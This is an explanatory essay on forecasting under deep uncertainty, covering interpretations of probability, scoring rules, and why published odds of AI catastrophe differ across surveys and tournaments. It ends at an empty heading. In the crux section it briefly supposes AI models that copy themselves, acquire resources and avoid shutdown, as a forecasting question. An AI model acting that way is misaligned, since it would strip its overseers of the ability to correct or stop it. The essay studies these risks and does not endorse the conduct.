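# Forecasting under deep uncertainty: putting probabilities on the outcomes of a transformative technology

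## What makes a new technology hard to put odds on?

Forecasting under deep uncertainty means estimating how likely various outcomes are when no record of similar events exists, experts disagree about how the world works, and there may be outcomes no one has thought of. Economists, statisticians and engineers have long faced this problem. It returns whenever a new technology could change a great deal at once, and most of the recent work concerns artificial intelligence. Informed people put the probability of an AI catastrophe anywhere from well under 1 percent to 25 percent or more. If two actuaries disagreed that much about house fires, an insurer would check their figures against the claims record. No such record exists for AI, so it helps to begin with what the figures could mean.

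A probability can describe chance in the world or a lack of knowledge. An atom with an even chance of decaying in the next hour has that chance whatever anyone knows about it. A card lying face down is already the ace of spades or some other card, so "1 in 52" describes only what the observer knows. *Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example where the two differ sharply: a suggested law of nature may be true, and so have a chance of 1, even though the evidence so far counts heavily against it. Questions about a new technology usually involve both chance and ignorance. Whether a method for controlling today's AI systems would also work on much stronger ones is mostly a matter of ignorance, and research may settle it. Whether a particular operator makes a particular mistake on a given day is closer to chance. A single figure of 10 percent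 doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from each, which matters because only the ignorance can shrink before the event.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The usual terms, "risk" and "uncertainty", come from economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations too nearly unique to group this way. A company that insures ten thousand houses can predict its total claims with little doubt, which is why Knight called a measurable uncertainty "not in effect an uncertainty at all".

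Knight's argument leaves room for putting a number on a unique event. He allowed that uniqueness does no harm where someone can calculate a real probability, though he thought this rare in business. He also thought that a person facing a single decision turns an opinion into the form "so many successes in so many trials" and then treats it like any other probability. For conduct in an isolated case, he saw no difference between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty. But he doubted that a sensible person regards many cases as isolated, since most gambles belong to a lifetime of gambles. His one exception was a decision that stakes a whole fortune or a life. A decision that risked human extinction would be that exception for everybody at once, with no later gambles to average out the loss.

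Keynes (1921) raised a more radical doubt in the same year. In *A Treatise on Probability*, he argued that a probability is a logical relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion, and that this relation need not have a number. A few probabilities have numbers, others can only be ranked, and some pairs cannot even be ranked. Suppose that one generalisation rests on a large number of experiments, a second rests on fewer experiments with more carefully varied conditions, and a third has a wider scope than either. Keynes held that there is no answer to which is most probable. He also gave the everyday example of a walker who sees a high barometer and black clouds. Rain may then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and the walker may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

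Ramsey (1922), reviewing Keynes's book, pointed out an odd consequence of its view, which is that two probabilities can be unequal although neither is greater. He traced the view to the fact that people find it hard to say which of two probabilities is larger. That seems a weak basis for it, since one could still be larger even if people struggle to tell which. But Keynes had a reply. When new statistics make a number possible, they produce a new probability on new evidence rather than revealing one that already existed on the old evidence. Anyone who says that the "true" probability of an AI catastrophe exists but is unknown has to answer this argument.

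Later, Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, gave examples of outcomes he thought could not be given odds, including the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He added that because people must act anyway, they behave as if they had calculated the odds.

The modern term is broader than either economist's. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defined deep uncertainty as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the forces at work, the probabilities of the model's key variables, or the value of the outcomes. Any one of these is enough. Because disagreement counts, a group can face deep uncertainty even when each member is confident in their own estimate, which describes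 the debate about AI fairly well.

### No trials, no agreed model, no full list

People who call a technology unprecedented may mean that there are no repeated trials, that experts disagree about which model applies, or that nobody has a complete list of possible outcomes. These are separate difficulties, though they often occur together.

The lack of repeated trials is the most familiar of these difficulties and, by itself, the least serious. Suppose a workshop makes one fair ten-sided die, rolls it once and melts it down. There are no earlier rolls to learn from, yet 1 in 10 is a good probability for each face because everyone agrees about how dice behave. Engineers reason in a similar way when they use tests of a new machine's parts to estimate how often the machine will fail.

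Disagreement over which model to use is harder to deal with, because more data may not resolve it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a current disagreement over how fast AI will improve once it matches people on key cognitive tasks. Some people expect continuous, visible gains over years. Others expect AI systems that automate AI research to compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a laboratory and out of public view. Still others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back for a decade or more. Even the most obvious evidence to watch, how much AI research AI systems do, is ambiguous. Rising automation could be the start of an acceleration, or laboratories could now need it just to maintain their present pace. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training,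 in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A probability calculated from one of these models depends on the choice of model, which the calculation does not test.

An incomplete list of outcomes can mislead people even when they agree about everything. Probabilities must add up to 1 across all possible outcomes, so a forecaster who leaves one out shifts its probability to the others. Knight allowed for occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment, and Lempert and colleagues warned that factors hard to imagine from today's experience may dominate the long-term future. Deciding how much probability to reserve for such things is a separate problem.

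Solving one of these problems can leave the others in place. A good historical parallel partly makes up for the lack of trials, but the rival camps will dispute whether the parallel holds. Settling their dispute would not add any outcomes to the list.

### What a probability for a single event means

On the subjective interpretation, a probability measures one person's degree of belief, so it doesn't require a set of similar cases. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 10 percent probability would consider $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens.

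The prices must also be consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to a disaster that begins by accident, 10 percent to one that begins by design, and only 15 percent to either happening, where both cannot occur. An opponent can sell this person a ticket on each disaster for 10 dollars, paying 100 dollars if that disaster happens, and buy from them a 100-dollar ticket on "either" for 15 dollars. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and the person loses 5 dollars. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Probabilities that obey the rules of the probability calculus are called coherent, and only coherent probabilities protect a person from a Dutch book.

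Coherence gives a one-off number a meaning, but it asks very little. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the most permissive version of the theory would license complete certainty that a particular sentence rules the universe, provided that the believer's other probabilities fell into line. One person can coherently put an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and another at 25. Nor does the betting analysis refute Keynes. It shows that one can usually extract a price from somebody, whereas he asked whether the evidence favours that price over one twice as high. (People whose buying and selling prices differ may be telling us that it does not, which is one motive for using ranges in place of single numbers.)

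Bets are also an especially poor measure of people's beliefs on this subject. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. He could not have spent the winnings, so his stake is a poor guide to his beliefs. The usual solution is to ask people what price they consider fair for a bet, whether or not they would place it. Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips, and the industry then adopted it as a schedule.

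### Grading forecasts

If coherence is too weak a test, we can compare the probabilities with what happens, but one event cannot settle much. When an event that a forecaster gave a 20 percent chance occurs, the forecaster may have been wrong, or this may have been the one case in five. We therefore have to judge calibration over many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 20 percent of the events given a 20 percent chance happen, and likewise for other levels. Knight partly anticipated this in 1921, when he suggested that one could group a person's decisions even where one could not group the situations, though he expected the method to work only within narrow limits.

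Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts are useless because they do not distinguish wet days from dry ones. Useful forecasts also need discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. For teaching, Kolassa uses an invented set of 64 forecasts that shows both properties.

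| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

This forecaster discriminates fairly well and is well calibrated in the middle of the scale, but poorly calibrated at the bottom, where two of eight supposedly impossible events happened.

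Forecasters use a scoring rule to summarize a record like this in one number. The best-known rule comes from meteorology, where people had argued for more than half a century over how to grade forecasts, according to Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains a version in which f is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for one forecast is (f − o)², the score for a set is the average, and lower is better. A forecast of 20 percent scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not.

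Kolassa's 64 forecasts have an average score of 0.199. That is the sum of a penalty for poor calibration (0.012) and a term for how unpredictable the events were as a group (0.249), minus a credit for sorting the events into groups with different frequencies (0.061), with a small difference due to rounding. Someone who gave every event the overall frequency, 30 in 64, would have been perfectly calibrated but had a worse score, 0.249.

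The squaring looks arbitrary, but it has a purpose. Suppose that a forecaster believes the probability is p and considers announcing f. The score that the forecaster should expect is

p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the announcement, and the term before it is smallest, at zero, when f equals p, so forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by announcing what they believe. A forecaster who believes 20 percent expects 0.16 from saying so, 0.20 from saying zero and 0.25 from saying 50 percent. Scoring by the plain distance between f and o, without the square, would not reward honesty in this way. The same forecaster would expect 0.32 from the truth and 0.20 from announcing zero, and would learn to call every unlikely event impossible. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule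 proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well.

The logarithmic score, which Gneiting credits to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the 20 percent forecast scores −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if the event happens and −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if it does not. The Brier score can never exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the forecast for an event that happens approaches zero, so the two "impossible" events in the table would have given that forecaster an infinite penalty. The choice of rule matters for rare disasters, where the disputed probabilities are all close to zero. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that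 the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, another such site, uses the logarithmic score.

Under either rule, a single question gives little evidence about which forecast was better. If no AI catastrophe occurs, a person who said 1 percent gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a person who said 20 percent gets 0.04. Lower scores are better, but both people thought a catastrophe unlikely, so this outcome barely helps to decide between their forecasts.

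### Superforecasters

Scores of this kind are used to identify "superforecasters", people selected for high accuracy in past tournaments of short-range forecasting. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered questions about world politics and economics, and each year the project gave the title to roughly the top 2 percent. Superforecasters thus earned their record on many questions with clear answers, most of which were known within about a year.

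It is unclear how far such a record carries over to AI. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has a resolved forecast on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people), and that good calibration on short, precise questions does not guarantee it on long, vague ones. They add that AI researchers know the subject but have no particular training in forecasting, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but have no particular training in AI, and that no evidence yet establishes how much weight each group deserves.

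## How much of the spread in AI catastrophe odds comes from the question?

We can compare AI researchers' forecasts with superforecasters' only when both groups forecast the same event, and many published odds of AI catastrophe concern different events. "Doom" may mean that every human dies, that people survive but permanently lose control over their future, that a tenth of the population dies, or just that things go badly. The figures also differ in whether they have a deadline, and in whether they assume that somebody builds very advanced AI or allow for the chance that nobody does. A published figure may also be one person's guess, a group's median (the middle answer), or a group's mean, which a minority of high answers can pull up.

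Logic determines the direction of some of these differences. Extinction cannot be more probable than "extinction or permanent disempowerment", nor a disaster by 2050 more probable than the same disaster by 2100. What a question assumes also matters. Someone who thinks that advanced AI has an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, that its arrival would bring a 10 percent chance of disaster, and that there is no such risk without it should answer 10 percent to a question that assumes advanced AI and 8 percent to one that doesn't. We can only learn from people's actual answers how large the differences are in practice and whether the answers follow this logic at all.

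### What Amodei and Hinton said

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a figure of 25 percent more than once. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at a conference in Washington in September 2025. Amodei replied, "I really hate that term," then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". He set no deadline and did not define the bad outcome. The two figures add up to 100 percent, which leaves no probability for outcomes in between. He was probably speaking loosely when he gave both figures.

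The press made Amodei's answer more precise than he had, using phrases that were not his. Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the figure as the chance of a "society-ending disaster".

His earlier figure was lower. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him as guessing that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". His wording was also different, and "go wrong" sounds milder than the 2025 phrase, "go really, really badly". If he meant a worse outcome in 2025, his worry grew by more than the difference between the two figures. He may equally have meant the same outcome both times and picked a rounder number in 2025, without having grown more worried.

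Geoffrey Hinton's figure is easier to interpret because it has an event and a deadline. In late 2024, the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reported that he saw a "10% to 20%" chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades, though only the range is in quotation marks and the rest is the newspaper's paraphrase. The article presented the range as an increase from an earlier 10 percent, which it described as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome for humanity". Extinction is narrower than catastrophe, so this comparison over time also mixes two questions.

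At first sight Hinton and Amodei nearly agree. But Hinton's range, as reported, leaves out every disaster with survivors and everything after about 2055, while Amodei's covers both. Someone who shared all of Hinton's beliefs could answer Amodei's question with 25 percent, or with 40. (Axios also gave Elon Musk's p(doom) as up to 20 percent, with no event or date.)

### Four questions to the same researchers

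Surveys avoid some of this looseness because everyone reads the same words. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper two years later. Respondents answered a general question about the long-run impact of advanced AI, and most also answered one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

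| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as human extinction, assuming that machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
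| The same outcome, with no deadline, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Some of these answers are in the wrong order. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the question about losing control had the higher mean answer and twice the median. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The difference is also unlikely to be an accident of who got which question, since the 3.2-point gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance. Perhaps people gave higher answers because a named cause is easier to picture than "future AI advances".

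The general question drew the lowest mean. It should have drawn the highest answers, because it assumes that advanced AI exists and an "extremely bad" impact includes extinction and perhaps other things. Respondents had to divide 100 percent among impacts ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have reminded them how many other ways things could turn out. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the three extinction questions as mostly consistent. That is fair for the medians, which are all 5 or 10 percent, but less so for the means, which range from 14.4 to 19.4 percent, or from 9 to 19.4 percent with the general question included.

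The choice between median and mean matters more than the wording does here. Researchers' estimate of the risk on the broad question about extinction or disempowerment can truthfully be reported as 5 percent, the median, or 16.2 percent, the mean. The median describes a typical respondent, and the mean is about three times as high because a minority gave very high answers. Another option is to report the share of respondents above some threshold. Across the four questions, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance.

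Even the trend depends on the question. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" impact fell from 14 to 9 percent, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment rose slightly, from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. (Only 149 people had answered the latter question in 2022, so the rise means little, but it is certainly not a fall by a third.)

### Who answers

Only 15 percent of the researchers invited took part. If people who worry about AI are more willing to fill in a survey about it, the results are too high. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the survey vaguely in the invitation and offering a $50 reward. They also checked for bias among those who answered and found none large enough to matter much. These checks are useful, but they can't show what the other 85 percent think. If half the respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, the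 share among everybody invited could in principle be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 percent.

The survey paper acknowledges that its respondents have no known skill at forecasting. It adds that when small changes in wording change the answers a lot, even the average answer to any one question is an uncertain guide.

Estimates also vary with how familiar people are with the arguments. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about the core ideas of AI safety were the least concerned. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may have more reason to study them. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations.

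Estimates can differ greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject, using nearly the same extinction-or-disempowerment question that the AI researchers had answered. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band, compared with 5 percent among the researchers. Most of that difference presumably comes from who chooses to attend such an event. The comparison is not exact because the audience picked from bands instead of writing a number, their question had an added parenthesis about "unimpeded" development, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

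### Two dates for nearly the same thing

The deadline in a risk question matters more if advanced AI arrives close to it, so opinions about arrival dates affect the risk figures. These opinions are at least as sensitive to wording as the risk figures are. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines could do so for every occupation, which they called "full automation of labor". They then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average forecast reached even odds in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

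An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the date people gave for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues say this is because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The questionnaire doesn't support this, since both versions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", though some respondents may have overlooked it. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had also first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking of a particular difficult job may be enough to make people give a later date. Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation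 is right.

Reversing the question also changes the forecast date. Half the survey's respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 50 percent chance of being reached, and the other half gave the probability of reaching it by certain years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's answers put the 50 percent point 17 years ahead, and the second group's put it 34 years ahead. The 2047 date combines the two formats with equal weight.

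### Slow progress and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to replace bold claims about AI with forecasts precise enough to check later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a selected group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make new forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer alongside them. Because the same panel answers many questions, researchers can change the deadline or the condition while keeping the event and the people largely the same.

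The ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, did this for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the event as an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

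| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The highest figure in the table is 125 times the lowest. Every figure is a median from the same panel, so the gap need not reflect any disagreement between experts. The condition alone makes a fivefold difference to the 2050 and 2100 figures, and more than a twelvefold difference to the 2030 figures.

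Combining the figures into a single probability also requires a view about how fast AI will progress. If the slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities, a person who accepted both medians and thought rapid progress 25 percent likely would put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 percent. Someone who thought rapid progress 75 percent likely would get 8 percent. Their headline figures would differ by a factor of two even though they agree about how dangerous AI would be in each scenario.

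Even this careful definition leaves room for interpretation, because it requires AI to be the cause. The experts also put the probability of a catastrophe from any source by 2100 at 15 percent if progress is rapid. Those who attributed most of the danger to AI wrote that it was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others treated the non-AI routes as substantial, separate risks. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same number of deaths from a future war, for example, but give different odds of an AI catastrophe because only one of them attributes the war to AI.

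### How bad is "catastrophic"?

The odds are much higher when the question sets a lower threshold for harm. In the same wave, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The corresponding figures for a catastrophe were 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress. For the smaller event, superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance and the public gave 35 percent.

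The word "catastrophic" can refer to outcomes of very different sizes. In June 2026 the University of Queensland (2026) announced that experts in an international study had judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. With pragmatic countermeasures, the number fell to five. The study's definition of catastrophe is much broader than the one behind the panel's 10 percent for a catastrophe by 2100. The Queensland study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The panel's definition requires around 800 million deaths, regardless of financial losses.

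### Percentages and "1 in X"

Changing the form of the answer can matter far more than any of this. The evidence comes from an experiment that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which experts and superforecasters estimated and debated such risks. Its organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, described the results in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

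When the graduates answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent from any cause and 2 percent from AI. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same group ten examples of known probabilities. These included 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. They then asked participants to give each risk in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million from AI.

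For AI, the estimate drops by a factor of 600,000, from 2 percent to about 1 in 30 million. The lower figure makes extinction by AI this century a third as likely as a particular newborn becoming president. Probably few people believe that, but such a large drop makes it hard to treat the 2 percent as a measurement of their views.

The experiment changed both the form of the answer and the examples. People asked for a percentage tend to answer with a number between 1 and 99, and few would think to write 0.0000033 percent, or 1 in 30 million. The examples may also have drawn people toward very small numbers. Separating the two effects would require one group that sees the examples and answers in percentages, and another that answers "1 in X" without seeing them. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger suggests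 that these people have little sense of very small probabilities, or that they just wanted to convey that the risk is very low.

Examples may still help. In the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true value of about 1 in 50,000. This was a single demonstration, and Karger added that nobody yet knows whether examples improve such estimates on average. Researchers could find out by testing different formats on rare events whose frequency they know.

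The more important uncertainty is whether experts would react as the public did. When Karger gave the interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a staff member expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that the public's answers had shifted by a factor of several hundred thousand, so the effect could be a thousand times smaller for superforecasters and still change their estimates completely. The panel's 0.08 percent is slightly reassuring because it shows that experts will give estimates well below 1 percent when they think a risk is that small.

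Karger also told an anecdote about intelligent people and low percentages, involving Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. By his account, an interviewer asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and she said she had to be an optimist and so would lean toward a lower risk. Her figure was about 15 percent, higher than the median answer to any of the four questions in the survey of AI researchers.

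### The disagreement that remains

People still disagree widely when they answer the same question. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers read an identical sentence about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 percent, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the researchers said 19 percent or more. The tournament's experts and superforecasters also shared a definition and a deadline, yet their final probabilities of extinction from AI differed about eightfold. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that differing definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive, but by no means all of it.

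Two forecasters who agree can therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of a hundred because their questions set different deadlines and conditions. People who answer the same question still differ several-fold, but the gap between two published figures reflects that disagreement only once the questions are matched. Few of the best-known figures answer matching questions, as these five show.

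| Figure | Source | Event | Deadline | Condition | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Amodei, in Axios | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None stated | One person's estimate |
| 10–20% | Hinton, in the Irish Examiner | Human extinction | Three decades | None stated | One person's range |
| 5% | AI researchers, in Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None stated | Median (the mean is 16.2%) |
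| 10% | Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Median |
| 2% | Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2100 | Slow AI progress by 2030 | Median |

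## Why do informed people still disagree after hearing each other out?

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to resolve disagreements between forecasters by having them explain their reasons to one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, who spent four months on four stages of forecasting and team discussion. The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so on long-run questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

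The discussion changed few minds. When it ended, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. For an AI catastrophe (the death of more than 10 percent of people), the figures were 2.13 and 12 percent. Experts also gave higher odds than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and from engineered diseases, but the gap was widest for AI.

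The relative gap between the two groups narrows for later dates. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' (0.02 against 0.0001 percent). For 2050 it was about 37 times as high, and for 2100 about 8 times. At least some of the disagreement therefore seems to be about when AI becomes dangerous.

Answers differed far more within each group than between the two groups' medians. Among the 88 superforecasters who gave odds of AI extinction by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. That factor exaggerates the disagreement, since people who write "1 in a million" and "1 in a trillion" may both just mean "no". The spread among the 29 AI experts is more informative, because all but two gave answers between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, and people at opposite ends of that range should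 want very different things done. Since the experts disagree this much with each other, knowledge of AI can't be the whole explanation.

### Was it the format?

Some participants blamed the tournament itself. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and then often waiting more than a week for teammates to respond. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such a complex subject and had wanted to set up calls. Among the experts, 51 percent dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them.

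The institute designed a second study to answer these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organisers chose both groups for their opposed views, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

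The event was an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Skeptics read essays arguing for concern, and most questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarize that person's view.

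| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The discussions caused little of even this small movement. The skeptics' mean forecast fell, moving away from the concerned group's higher forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from governments and the public that spring. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

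Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagree. In a final survey, each side listed its opponents' best arguments, and the lists largely matched what those opponents had written. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because a person can summarize an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

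### The search for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change the minds of people who disagree. If the two camps differed mainly over what AI would do in the next few years, they should have been able to name an event by 2030 that would bring their views closer together. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. For each of these, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their probability of an existential catastrophe if it did.

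The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One pair of participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, shows how the calculation works. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2 percent and would barely change that figure either way. Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9 percent and would go up to 30.5 percent if the tests found these abilities and down to 19.4 percent if they did not. The gap between them would thus grow from 22.7 points to about 30 after a positive finding and shrink to about 19 after a negative one. Blake thought a positive finding 15 percent likely and Yael 31.5 percent. With a compromise figure of 22 percent, the expected gap is

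0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

That is about one point less than before. On Rosenberg and colleagues' logarithmic measure, the question removes about 5 percent of the pair's disagreement. Nearly all the expected agreement comes from the case where nothing alarming turns up and the concerned side becomes a little less worried.

A low figure like this partly follows from the skeptics' starting point. A coherent forecaster's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1 percent can therefore see at most a 10 percent chance of rising to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. For the same reason, forecasters who are nearly certain expect to stay that way, whether or not they are right.

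For each camp, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25 to 6 percent if at least three of five named alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) halved theirs. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered that question would not change their estimates. Skeptics would learn most from seeing the median superforecaster reach 5 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mainly treating a trusted person's change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared, which is reasonable. But relying on different people also means that neither camp expects to learn much from what persuades the other.

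### Slow change and long arguments

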